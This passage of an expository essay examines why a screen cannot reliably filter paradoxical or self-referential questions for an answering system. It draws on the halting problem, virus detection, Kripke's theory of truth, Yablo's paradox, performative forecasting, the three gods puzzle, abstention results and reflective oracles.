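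Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, give a quick method for deciding whether a program halts on one common type of Turing machine. The proportion of programs it works for approaches 100% as the number of states in the program grows. This is because the machine's tape has a left end, and a typical program soon runs off it, which stops the computation. The argument fails for machines whose tape extends forever in both directions. On those machines, about 13.5% of large programs are still easy to settle, because none of their instructions leads to the halting state.

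Other results are less favourable. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, consider programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed amount longer than in any other language. In such a language, every method's error rate stays above some positive level as programs get longer, even if the method can toss coins. The level differs between methods, and for any error rate above zero, some method gets down to it at infinitely many program lengths, though not at every length.

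These percentages depend heavily on the programming language. Valmari invents a language called SpaciousC++, in which a program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text consists of spaces and otherwise halts at once. Every C++ program has a version in this language, but almost all programs in it halt immediately, so a tester that only checks for the spaces is nearly always right. Yet it is no help with the programs that anyone would want to test. Similarly, a screen that is right about 99% of randomly generated questions might do much better or much worse on the questions people ask, and worse still on those an adversary chooses.

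The problem is solvable when the question includes a time limit. For example, a screen can check the question "Does T print yes within a million steps?" by running T three times for a million steps each, supplying "yes", "no" and a refusal in turn at the ASK instruction. If the correct answer is the same in all three runs, the question is harmless.

R is not a problem here either, because it has to run a copy of the screen before it can print anything. If the screen needs more than a million steps to judge R, R cannot print yes in time. The correct answer is therefore no whatever the system replies, and the screen can safely pass the question. This does not hold for a screen that decides well within the limit, because R may have time to run it and do the opposite.

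The time limit has to cover the whole question, because "Does this program print yes for any input?" can involve infinitely many inputs even if the program finishes quickly on each. Rice proved that a checker fails on such properties even if it only has to be right about programs that always finish. Choosing a limit long enough to be safe doesn't work either. For programs of a given length, there is a time by which every program that will ever halt has halted, but as *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* explains, no program can compute this time for every length.

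Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one can determine whether any program on them halts. A program that runs for more steps than the computer has possible states must have repeated a state, and will loop forever. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans considers a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory. It has 2 to the power 131,072 possible states, a number with 39,457 digits (Evans mistakenly gives 81). Nobody could run a program long enough to apply this test.

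Finite problems can be hard even without such enormous running times. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) studies statements about their own meaning. Each statement contains ambiguous terms with two possible readings each, and claims that some combination of readings satisfies a given set of constraints. Three terms have 8 combinations, but 60 terms have more than a billion billion. Young proves that checking such claims is NP-complete, so a suitable combination is quick to verify, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case. Each statement is either true or false, so none is paradoxical. The difficulty comes from the constraints, and an ordinary puzzle with the same constraints would be just as hard.

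### The same problem in virus detection

Computer security has had a similar impossibility result since the 1980s. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether a program could tell viruses from all other programs. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect others, which means changing them so that they contain a copy of the virus, whether exact or altered.

Cohen's answer was a program much like R. It runs the proposed detector on itself, infects other programs if the detector finds that it is not a virus, and does nothing harmful if the detector finds that it is one, so the detector is wrong in both cases. Evans gives a proof similar to the one about T, using a program that runs an arbitrary program and then infects a file. The combined program infects the file only if the arbitrary program halts, so a perfect detector would solve the halting problem. The arbitrary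 program could spoil this argument too, by infecting files itself before running forever. Evans prevents this by redirecting the arbitrary program's writes to temporary copies of the files, which are later destroyed.

Cohen also faced the problem of disguised copies, because a virus can insert meaningless instructions into each new copy of itself. Cohen imagined a tool that decides whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Two versions could then each run this tool on the pair. If the tool finds them equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it finds them different, neither prints anything, so they behave alike.

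*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes five test attacks on a Unix computer, carried out with permission, in which a virus gained full control of the system in under an hour each time. For any particular virus, there is a detector that can catch it, for instance by looking for the line "1234567" at the start of a file, but the virus's author can get past that detector by changing the line to "123456". Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many others.

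Makers of antivirus software took this route. According to Spinellis (2002), scanners typically searched files for patterns from thousands of known viruses, and vendors regularly sent out new patterns. Spinellis proved that reliably identifying even one known virus of limited length can be NP-complete if the virus changes as it spreads. But a detector that also flags a few harmless programs of the same general form needs only time proportional to the file's length. Users tolerate these false alarms because harmless programs rarely match a known virus's pattern.

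That tolerance depends on the patterns being long enough. Spinellis notes that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music is likely to contain any given sequence of four bytes, so if a virus leaves only a short recognisable pattern, the scanner will either raise false alarms or miss infections. Evans describes vendors as choosing between annoying their customers with false alarms and missing too many real viruses.

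Evans also points out that the impossibility result does not rule out changing a suspicious program instead of classifying it. A computer can block the program's access to other files while running it, so that it cannot infect them whether or not it is a virus, but this also stops useful programs from saving their work. A screen could similarly disable ASK in a program before passing the question to the system. The reply could then no longer affect the program, but the system would be answering about the altered program, which may behave differently from the one the user asked about.

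## Questions that become self-referential through facts about the world

A screen with unlimited computing power could settle the questions about R and T, because each came with the full text of a program. Computing power doesn't help when a question leaves out relevant facts. For example, the right answer to "Will the next word on the monitor in room 14 be no?" depends on what controls the monitor.

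| What the monitor in room 14 shows | Correct answer if the system replies yes | Correct answer if it replies no | Replies that turn out right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train times, with "delayed" as the next word | no | no | no |
| The system's own replies | no | yes | neither |
| The opposite of each reply, because of a practical joke | yes | no | both |

A person can find out which row applies by walking into room 14, but not by studying the question. The row that applies can also change, so the screen's verdict can be correct when it passes the question and wrong by the time the system replies if someone swaps the cables in between.

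The screen could refuse every question about a monitor it cannot trace, but a reply can also affect things other than monitors. For example, "Will the next word Maria says be no?" is harmless unless Maria is reading the system's replies aloud.

### Nixon and Jones

Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) makes the same point about statements. In its example, Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false", and says nothing else about Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Normally we could check Jones's claim by going through Nixon's assertions and counting the false ones.

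Suppose, though, that Nixon made eleven assertions about Watergate. Five are true, five are false, and the eleventh is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If the eleventh is false, then most of Nixon's assertions are false, as Jones says, so the eleventh is true. If it is true, then most of them are true, so Jones is wrong and the eleventh is false. If Nixon had made one more true assertion, there would be no paradox and Jones would be wrong.

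Neither man has to know that his statement is part of a paradox. Kripke concludes that there can be "no syntactic or semantic 'sieve'" that removes the paradoxical sentences and keeps the good ones. This goes further than the failure of word lists, because someone can fully understand Jones's sentence and still not know whether it is paradoxical.

Kripke also retells a story about the philosophers Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore. Russell once asked Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered this the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. But if everything else Moore said was true, his "no" cannot simply be false. If it were, Moore would not always have told the truth, so the "no" would be true. Anyone who has told even one other lie can truthfully answer no. Similarly, a system that has made mistakes can correctly answer no to "Are all your answers correct?",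 but a system whose other answers are all correct cannot.

### Grounded sentences

To check a statement about the truth of other statements, we have to check those statements, which may in turn be about the truth of others. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if this process eventually reaches sentences that don't mention truth and these settle the matter. He makes the idea precise by handing out verdicts in stages:

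1. At the start, only sentences that can be judged without knowing what "true" applies to get a verdict. "Snow is white" comes out true.
2. At the next stage, "'Snow is white' is true" comes out true. So does "Some sentence printed in the *New York Daily News* on October 7, 1971, is true", if the paper printed "Snow is white" that day.
3. One stage later, the claim that the sentence about the newspaper is true comes out true as well.

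A sentence of the form "A or B" is judged true as soon as one part is, even if the other has no verdict. A claim about all sentences of some kind is judged false as soon as it has one counterexample. Verdicts never change once given. After all the finite stages, the process combines their verdicts and continues until a stage adds nothing new. The grounded sentences are those that have a verdict by then.

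Neither "This sentence is false" nor "This sentence is true" ever gets a verdict. Kripke separates the two by asking whether we could add a verdict ourselves without causing a conflict. We could add either verdict to "This sentence is true", just as either answer to "Will you answer yes?" would be correct. Both verdicts cause a conflict for "This sentence is false", just as either answer to "Will you answer no?" would be wrong, and Kripke calls only such sentences "paradoxical". "Either this sentence or its negation is true" can consistently be true but not false. It resembles the forecast of a company's profit that had only one correct value.

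Sentences that refer to each other can still be grounded. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's lawyer, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. If Dean has also said something else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's statement is false, whether or not Dean's statement about Nixon is true. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's statement about him is true. A screen that rejected all mutual references would reject both statements, even though anyone who knew the facts could judge them.

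### Harder than the halting problem

A screen might therefore try to pass only grounded questions. Even with all the facts, it could not do this in general. In *The truth is never simple* (1986), Burgess worked out how difficult the problem is. Speranski (2017) explains in *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth* that the sentences of arithmetic with a truth predicate that come out true under Kripke's rules form a "Π¹₁-complete" set.

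This makes the problem much harder than the halting problem. Picking out Kripke's true sentences is exactly as hard as deciding, for every program that reads whole numbers one at a time, whether it will eventually stop no matter which endless sequence of numbers it receives. If a program halts on a single given input, we can find out by running it for long enough, but we can't test all the endless sequences one by one, because there are too many even for an infinite list. A device that solved the halting problem would not be enough, nor would a device that solved it for programs equipped with the first device, and so on for any finite number of steps.

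The endless sequences arise because a sentence can be about infinitely many others, each of which is about infinitely many more. Choosing one sentence at each step traces a path, which can be written as a sequence of numbers. If a sentence is true only when everything it is about is true, it can be judged "true" only if every such path ends.

Burgess's result is about true sentences, but it also applies to grounded ones. Let L be the sentence "This sentence is false". For any sentence A, the sentence "A, or L is true" is grounded exactly when A is true. A method for identifying the grounded sentences would therefore also identify the true ones.

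The difficulty comes from sentences about infinitely many others. If ten sentences are only about each other and known facts, at most ten stages can add a new verdict, and a person could work through them on paper. Nixon's and Jones's statements take even less work to evaluate, and the hard part is finding out what each of them said.

### Two questions that each pass inspection

The missing fact can be another question. Suppose that a user asks a system these two questions in a row:

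- "Will your answer to my next question be yes?"
- "Was your answer to my last question no?"

Each question can be harmless by itself. A system that knows the next question will be whether Paris is in France can correctly answer yes to the question about its next answer. It can answer the question about its last answer by looking at the conversation so far. But when the second question immediately follows the first, no pair of answers is truthful.

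| Answer about the next question | Answer about the last question | Which answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the one about the last question, because the previous answer was not no |
| yes | no | the one about the next question, because the following answer was not yes |
| no | yes | the one about the next question, because the following answer was yes |
| no | no | the one about the last question, because the previous answer was no |

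A screen that inspects questions as they arrive has no good time to intervene. When the user asks about the system's next answer, the question that will cause the trouble has not been asked yet. When the user then asks about the last answer, the correct reply is already fixed and the system can give it, but doing so makes its previous answer wrong. If the system answered no to the first question, it can keep that answer correct by refusing the second, but then it refuses a question it could have answered correctly.

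The two questions could also come from different users who have never met, if each asks about the system's answer to the other. A screen that has access to every question in the loop can easily check whether they can all be answered truthfully. If each question only asks whether the answer to another is yes or whether it is no, the screen can count the questions that ask whether the answer is no. No set of answers is truthful if that number is odd, and two sets are if it is even. For example, if both questions ask whether the other answer is no, the system can truthfully answer yes to either question and no to the other.

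### Yablo's list and the dispute over circularity

A screen could record which questions are about which others and refuse any question that closes a loop. This would not catch the endless list described earlier, in which each question asks whether the system will answer no to all the later ones, because the list contains no loop. Yablo devised the original list of sentences to refute the idea that a total ban on self-reference, even if excessive, would at least prevent paradox.

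The paradox arises only if the list is endless. If the list stops at question 100, that question has no later questions to be about, so its correct answer is automatically yes. The correct answer to each of the other 99 is then no. Whether question 5 is harmless or part of a paradox therefore depends on whether the list ends.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* describes Roy Sorensen's version of the paradox, in which each student in a queue thinks, "Some of the students behind me are now thinking an untruth." Whether this is paradoxical depends on whether the queue has an end. If it does, the last student is wrong and all the others are right. If it doesn't, there is no consistent way to say who is right, although every student is thinking the same words.

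Schlechta (2025), in *Further Comments on Yablo's Construction*, proves that Yablo's pattern appears in every paradox without loops in which each sentence denies some of the others. For a finite set of questions, looking for loops is enough, provided the screen can tell which questions are about which. If there are no loops, at least one question is about none of the others, so the system can settle such questions first, then the questions about them, and so on.

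Philosophers disagree about whether Yablo's list is circular. Graham Priest argued in 1997 that it is, because all its sentences come from one formula, which amounts to "no number greater than x satisfies this formula". The formula refers to itself even if the sentences do not. In *Is Yablo's paradox non-circular?*, J. C. Beall defends Priest. Nobody can see a whole infinite list, and any part of it could continue in different ways, so we can only pick out the list by describing it. Beall argues that every available description is circular.

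One reply is that every formula of arithmetic with one gap is circular in Priest's sense, and most of them cause no paradox. Another reply, from Roy Cook, replaces the formula with infinitely long sentences, such as "Sentence 2 is false, and sentence 3 is false, and sentence 4 is false", and so on forever. Cook proved that this version is not circular in Priest's sense. Priest had already objected that finite reasoners can only handle such a list through a finite rule for producing it.

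Priest's objection has some force for screens, since a user can only send a finite question, and a finite question about an endless list has to include a rule for the list. A screen could look for such rules, although an asker can use the diagonal lemma to hide them in arithmetic. Examining only the items on the list would not be enough, because according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey Ketland proved that standard arithmetic cannot derive a contradiction from the sentences taken one by one, without the general rule that covers them all.

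### Answers that act through their readers

A question can also become self-referential because people act on the answer. Suppose that in January a newspaper publishes a system's answer to "Will coffee cost more in March than it does now?" If the answer is yes, coffee roasters stock up in January, buy little in March, and the price falls. If the answer is no, they wait until March to buy, and the price rises. Like the question about the new road, this one has no right answer. The same question is harmless if a student asks it privately for a school essay, because the reply doesn't affect the price.

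Researchers call forecasts that change what they predict "performative". Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to customers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. A forecast that nobody reads or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, is too broad in saying that this happens whenever a model's prediction concerns people. A screen that rejected every question calling for a prediction about people would refuse most of the questions for which businesses and governments want forecasts.

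A more selective screen has to predict what coffee will cost in March if the system answers yes and what it will cost if the system answers no. Forecasting the price of coffee is the job of the system behind the screen, so a screen that could do it reliably for every possible reply would leave little need for the system. A screen that can't do this will classify questions unreliably.

Other machines may read a system's answers. The online essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes two hypothetical predictors that have no information about themselves but learn of each other's forecasts. By adjusting to each other, they could reach a forecast that comes true because they made it. Keeping a system ignorant of itself therefore does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts.

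Past records may not show how forecasts affect outcomes either. If the bank always gives the same prediction for customers with the same finances, its records never show how such a customer would have done after a different prediction, so nobody can separate the effect of being poor from the effect of paying higher interest. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of a prediction generally can't be recovered from such data. They also show that it can be recovered under some conditions, for example if the predictions contain some randomness and the bank records them. This method works best for decisions that a bank makes thousands of times, and helps much less with a question about one startup or one election.

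Another approach is to map the routes by which a forecast could affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who order social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In its simplified model, cases are always low with distancing and high without it. No single forecast is then right, as with the earlier question about a probability below one half. But if asked about each policy separately, the system can correctly answer that there will be few cases with distancing and many without it. These answers are right whatever the officials decide after reading them.

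Boeken and colleagues also prove when this is guaranteed to work. Suppose we know which things can influence which, but not how. A correct forecast is then certain to exist only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome except through the condition in the question (here, distancing), and no hidden factor affects both the condition and the outcome. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home without an order, a correct forecast is no longer guaranteed to exist. A screen could check a diagram of these influences automatically, but someone who understands epidemics and how officials behave has to draw it.

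### When the best answer survives being announced

An answer can affect the world and still be the right one to give. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a condition that allows for this, for an oracle that chooses its answer from a fixed list. The list includes a blank answer, ∅, which means that the oracle outputs nothing. They call a question "top answer preserving" if

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)).

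Here o is the oracle's actual output, R(o′) is the score that an answer o′ on the list would earn, E is the expected value, and argmax gives the answer or answers with the highest expected score. The left side assumes that the oracle stays silent, and the right side drops that assumption. The condition means that the oracle's output does not change which answer is best.

Suppose we ask which of three shares will rise most next week. If the oracle gives no answer, Ash will rise by 5%, Birch by 3% and Cedar by 1%. The oracle gets full marks if the share it names rises most.

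Suppose Ash would rise by 5% and Birch by 3% if the oracle named neither share. If being named adds one percentage point, naming Birch lifts it only to 4%, still behind Ash. Ash is the best answer with or without an announcement, so the question meets the condition. But if being named adds three points, naming Birch lifts it to 6%, ahead of Ash. The oracle can then make either share the winner by naming it, so the question fails the condition.

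A question about a ranking can be safe when a question about the exact figure is not. Even when being named adds only one point, "By how much will Ash rise?" fails the condition if answering it has the same effect on the price, because the best answer changes from 5% to 6%.

To check the condition directly, a screen would have to forecast all three prices after silence and after each of the three names. At most one of these four situations will happen, so nobody can compare all the forecasts with the results. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not provide a procedure for checking the condition.

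A rough estimate is sometimes enough. Ash leads by two points, so the question passes if no announcement can move a share by that much. That may be easy to establish when the company is huge and the oracle is little known, but impossible when the company is small and every trader follows the oracle. Nobody has to study the readers to screen a question about next year's eclipses.

Short deadlines help for the same reason. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead, so that new health measures would have little effect on the numbers they were forecasting. A screen could enforce such a limit without predicting anyone's reaction, but it would have to refuse questions about next winter, because officials would still have time to act on the answer.

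## Refusal as an answer: the three gods puzzle and "Will you abstain?"

When a screen refuses a question, the asker can draw conclusions from the refusal. Philosophers have worked out how much a refusal can reveal, mostly by arguing about the three gods puzzle.

George Boolos published the three gods puzzle in 1996 as the hardest logic puzzle ever. Three gods, A, B and C, are True, False and Random in some order. True always tells the truth, False always lies, and Random does one or the other depending on the flip of a coin in his brain. The solver has to work out which god is which by asking three yes-or-no questions, each addressed to one god. The gods understand English but answer "da" or "ja". One of these words means yes and the other means no, but the solver doesn't know which.

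Boolos set no limits on what the solver may ask. In *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, Rabern and Rabern (2008) use this freedom to ask each god, "Are you going to answer 'ja' to this question?" True cannot answer truthfully if "ja" means no, and False cannot lie if it means yes. A god's head explodes when he cannot give an answer consistent with his nature.

Here, which god's head explodes depends on what "ja" means, so the solver learns little about which god is which. A reworded version avoids this by asking each god whether his reply to this very question will be his own language's word for no. This amounts to "Will you answer no?", so True's head explodes. False can reply with either word, since both replies are lies.

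Random's head would also explode whenever his coin toss made him truthful. Rabern and Rabern therefore use this question in a version of the puzzle where the coin determines only which word Random says, so he can reply to anything. They also changed the rule because Boolos's Random does not always answer randomly. If someone asks him whether he is about to answer with a lie, he says no whether he is being truthful or lying.

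### Two questions instead of three

The three gods can be arranged in six ways. If they always answer yes or no, two questions have only four possible pairs of replies, so the solver needs a third question to distinguish all six arrangements. If a god can also fail to answer, each question has three outcomes and two questions have nine, which is enough as long as the solver can find questions that separate the six arrangements.

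Rabern and Rabern show how one question can separate three cases. In their simplest example, the gods are Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus, who all speak English and always tell the truth. The solver asks god A whether at least one of two things is true: that god B is Eurus, or that B is Zephyr and A will answer no to this very question.

| Who B is | What the question comes down to | A's reply |
|---|---|---|
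| Eurus | something true, whatever A replies | yes |
| Aeolus | something false, whatever A replies | no |
| Zephyr | "Will you answer no?" | none |

The solver now knows who B is and can ask B, whose head is still intact, about C.

A similar question solves Boolos's original puzzle in two steps. In 2010 Gabriel Uzquiano found a two-question solution to the version in which a coin flip determines which word Random says. Wheeler and Barahona (2012) explain in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions* that both solutions depend on True and False each being unable to answer certain questions, while Random will answer anything.

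One of Wheeler and Barahona's own questions shows how this helps. Suppose the gods agree to speak English and nobody can predict how Random's coin will land. The solver asks A whether A and B would give the same answer to "Is Lisbon south of Oxford?"

| A | B | C | A's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | Random | no |
| False | True | Random | yes |
| True | Random | False | none |
| False | Random | True | none |
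| Random | True | False | yes or no |
| Random | False | True | yes or no |

True and False always disagree about Lisbon, so True says no here and False, who has to lie, says yes. Neither can say anything reliable about Random, so if A says nothing, B must be Random. The solver can then ask C whether C and A would agree. C is False if the answer is yes and True if it is no. If A replies, three arrangements remain, and B is not Random in any of them. The solver then asks B whether B and C would agree, and each arrangement leads to a different outcome.

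Uzquiano also proposed a harder puzzle in which Random may say yes, say no or stay silent, depending on the roll of a three-sided die. If A stays silent, either A or B could be Random, which leaves four possible arrangements. One more question has only three possible outcomes, so it cannot separate all four. Wheeler and Barahona prove that any opening question can leave four arrangements. Random could respond in any of the three ways, so the two arrangements in which A is Random remain possible after every outcome. The other four arrangements are divided among three outcomes, so at least one outcome leaves two of them as well, making four in total. The solver therefore needs three questions.

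Because Random can also stay silent, the asker learns less from the other gods' silence. Similarly, if a question-answering system abstains when it is busy or cautious, the asker cannot be sure what an abstention means, whereas the asker would learn a lot from it if the system abstained only on unanswerable questions.

Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga (2018), in *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in its purest form*, object that the two-question solutions break Boolos's rules. On their reading, every god has to answer, so the solver may only ask questions that the gods can answer, and needs three of them. The solver therefore has to screen out even questions that only might be paradoxical. The question about Eurus and Zephyr is one of these, since it is paradoxical only if B is Zephyr, and the solver doesn't know who B is.

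### When a refusal changes the correct answer

A system that can abstain has three possible replies, and a question can mention all of them.

| Question | Correct answer if the system replies yes | Correct answer if it replies no | Correct answer if it abstains | Replies that turn out right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will you answer no to this question? | no | yes | no | neither |
| Will you answer no to this question or abstain on it? | no | yes | yes | neither |
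| Will you abstain on this question? | no | no | yes | no |

"Will you abstain on this question?" is easy to answer correctly. The system only has to say no, which is true because it has answered. But if a screen makes the system refuse the question, the system has abstained and the correct answer becomes yes.

This can mislead anyone who checks the screen's work afterwards. Suppose an engineer works out the correct answer to each refused question and compares it with what the system would have said. For this question the system would have said no, and that would have been correct if the screen had let it answer. Because the screen refused, the correct answer is now yes, so the refusal appears to have prevented a mistake.

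"Will you answer no to this question or abstain on it?" has no right reply. Its counterpart in the theory of truth is the strengthened liar, "This sentence is not true." One response to the ordinary liar, "This sentence is false," is to hold that it is neither true nor false, just as a system might abstain on "Will you answer no?" But if the strengthened liar is false, or neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it claims, so it is true. And if it is true, then it is not true.

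Adding more kinds of reply doesn't help. A system could have separate replies for "I don't know", "I refuse" and "that question makes no sense", but someone could then ask it, "Will you give any reply other than yes?" If it says yes, the correct answer is no, and if it gives any other reply, the correct answer is yes.

Kripke's theory of truth assigns no truth value to either kind of liar sentence. Someone describing the theory from outside can therefore say that the strengthened liar is not true, but saying so in the language the theory describes would bring back the paradox. Similarly, a system that abstains gives no false answers, which may be all its makers want, but only someone outside the system can give the correct answer.

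### What a reader can infer from an abstention

After abstaining, the system can often reveal the correct answer in its reply to the next question. Suppose it abstains on "Will you answer no to this question or abstain on it?" A colleague of the asker, who did not see the abstention, then asks, "Did you abstain on the previous question?" The system can truthfully answer yes, and the colleague can infer that the correct answer to the previous question was also yes.

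A screen has no good reason to refuse the colleague's question, because the earlier reply is already fixed. Refusing it would also achieve little if the conversation is on record.

Abstentions can also reveal facts unrelated to the system. For example, a system might be asked, "Is the museum closed tomorrow, and will you answer no to this question?" If the museum is open tomorrow, the correct answer is no whatever the system replies. If the museum is closed, the question reduces to "Will you answer no?", so both yes and no are wrong. If the system knows the opening hours and abstains only when it has no correct answer, its abstention reveals that the museum is closed.

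This is harmless when the question is about a museum, but an asker could replace the museum with a secret. A screen that must not reveal the secret has to refuse the question even when the system could have answered it. If the screen looks up the facts first and refuses only when necessary, its refusals reveal what it found.

### Declared abstention and endless silence

A questioner can easily see a god's head explode, but a god who says nothing could still be thinking. The questioner can therefore draw conclusions from silence only if the system declares that it is abstaining.

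Declaring abstentions has a drawback, though. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) studies how many questions a system can answer if it is never wrong and may abstain.

One of Imamura's examples is a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, assumed to be consistent. The theory proves some sentences, refutes others by proving their negations, and leaves the rest open. We might want a system that answers yes to every sentence the theory proves and no to every sentence it refutes, with any behavior allowed on the rest. A program can do this if it is allowed to run forever. It goes through all possible proofs in order, answering yes if it finds a proof of the sentence and no if it finds a proof of the negation. It never stops on sentences that the theory leaves open.

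No program can cover all these sentences if it must always reply with yes, no or a declared abstention. Imamura takes this from a result that Raymond Smullyan published in 1958, but "Will you answer no or abstain?" also shows why. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that is provably equivalent to the claim that the system does not answer yes to G. The theory can prove how any finished run of a program ends, which leads to trouble in each case:

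- If the system answers yes to G, the theory proves that it does, and so refutes G. The system should have answered no.
- If the system answers no or abstains, the theory proves that it did not answer yes, and so proves G. The system should have answered yes.

If the system runs forever on G, it also fails to answer yes, so G is true. But there is no finished run from which the theory could prove this, so G can remain among the sentences that the theory leaves open, which the system was never supposed to answer. If the system instead declares that it abstains, the theory can use that finished run to settle G.

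The result doesn't apply to every subject. A program can decide every sentence of arithmetic that uses addition but not multiplication, so a system could answer all of those correctly without abstaining. Imamura shows that some sets of questions are harder, and even a program that may run forever cannot cover them without error.

Most users would rather get fewer answers and know when to stop waiting. With a time limit, the system declares that it is abstaining instead of running forever without answering, but it also abstains on questions that it would have answered a minute later.

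### When a system can say "I don't know"

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves that some systems need such a limit. In its main example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, each delivering the drug at its own rate. The problem is to decide how long each treatment should last so that the total time is as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the patient should receive only the faster treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the time is equally good.

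The difficulty is that a question can state the same rate in different ways, such as "1/2", "1 divided by 2", or a program that computes the number to any precision. Bastounis and colleagues prove that for some collections of problems like this one, a program can answer every problem correctly if each has a single fixed wording. But if the program must accept every equivalent wording and always answer, it will be wrong infinitely often.

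Anyone who has the system's code can write questions that it gets wrong. If the programming language is MATLAB, there are a trillion such questions, each at most 3,312 characters longer than the code. The questions only have to contain the part of the code that handles this kind of arithmetic, which may be small. But a language model that does arithmetic with the same parameters as everything else has no such part.

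These medical questions are self-referential. In a simplified version, the question defines the two rates by programs that run a copy of the system on the question itself. Until the copy answers, both programs output the digits of 1/2. If the copy recommends only the first treatment, the second rate becomes higher than 1/2 by too little to conflict with the digits already output, and the patient should have received only the second treatment. If the copy recommends anything else, the first rate becomes the higher one, and the patient should have received only the first treatment. Any recommendation is therefore wrong. If the system declares that it doesn't know, the rates stay equal, and every recommendation would have been right.

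A system that can give up does better. Bastounis and colleagues describe a program that receives a question and a time limit in minutes. Within that limit, it replies either "I know", with a correct answer and a proof, or "I don't know". If the question has only one correct answer, the program will find it given enough time. One problem in the collection has several correct answers, and the program replies "I don't know" to every wording of it, no matter how much time it has.

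The program needs the number of minutes because it has no other way to determine when to stop. If two rates differ, computing more digits will eventually show it. If they are equal, the digits agree forever, and a program that has compared a million digits cannot rule out a difference in the next one. The set of questions the program can eventually answer is in Σ₁ but not Δ₁, which means that a program can confirm in finite time that a question belongs to the set, but no program can correctly decide membership for every question. "I don't know" therefore means that the time ran out, and the user cannot tell whether another hour would have helped.

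If a system always answers, checking its answers with a separate program does not solve the problem. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even a checker that makes random choices cannot guarantee a better than even chance of being right about every such answer.

They also conclude that any AI with human-like intelligence must face this paradox, because people give the same answer to equivalent questions. This conclusion is less convincing than the theorem, which concerns a system that handles every possible wording correctly, including rates defined by arbitrary programs. No person can do that. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) accepts that current language models don't have this consistency either, and so does not apply the theorem to them directly.

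Ravikumar also distinguishes the theorem's "I don't know" from what engineers usually mean by abstention, where a model declines to answer when its estimated confidence falls below some threshold. Such a model can still be confidently wrong, whereas the program that Bastounis and colleagues describe answers only when it has a proof. Ravikumar nevertheless treats the theorem as one reason to reward abstention when testing models. The theorem is hardly needed to justify this, because a random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns a quarter of a point on average and an abstention earns nothing, so the test favours models that guess.

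### Flipping a coin

A system can also reply at random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that this can remove the contradiction, as long as the questions are about probabilities.

Their oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines. The machines may flip coins, and they may also consult the oracle. A question consists of a machine M and a threshold p between 0 and 1, and it concerns whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. The machine has to finish with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. The oracle's reply, O(M, p), is also 0 or 1, and an oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules:

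- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either reply and may choose between them at random with any odds. It makes a fresh random choice each time a machine consults it.

Now take a machine X that queries the oracle about X at threshold ½ and outputs the opposite of the result, 1 − O(X, ½). Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1. Then X outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

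- If q is below one half, X outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always reply 1, so q is 1, which is a contradiction.
- If q is above one half, X outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always reply 0, so q is 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If q is exactly one half, X outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules then allow both replies, and there is no contradiction.

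The oracle therefore has to flip a fair coin. If X used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to reply 1 with probability 0.7, so that X would output 1 with probability 0.3.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys the rules for all machines at once, including machines that query the oracle about each other in loops. They also prove that one can make any oracle obey the rules on a given set of questions without changing its answers to any others.

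The coin flip does not produce a correct answer to "Will you answer no to this question?" X always outputs the opposite of the reply it has just received, so the reply is always wrong as a prediction of that output. The oracle avoids error only because the question is about how often X outputs 1, and when X does so exactly half the time, both replies count as right.

A coin flip is also less informative than a declared abstention, because the user can't tell a random 1 from a certain one. The user can find out more by changing the threshold. The oracle always replies 1 when asked about X at a threshold of 0.49 and always replies 0 at 0.51, so X must output 1 about half the time.

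### How far a program can imitate the oracle

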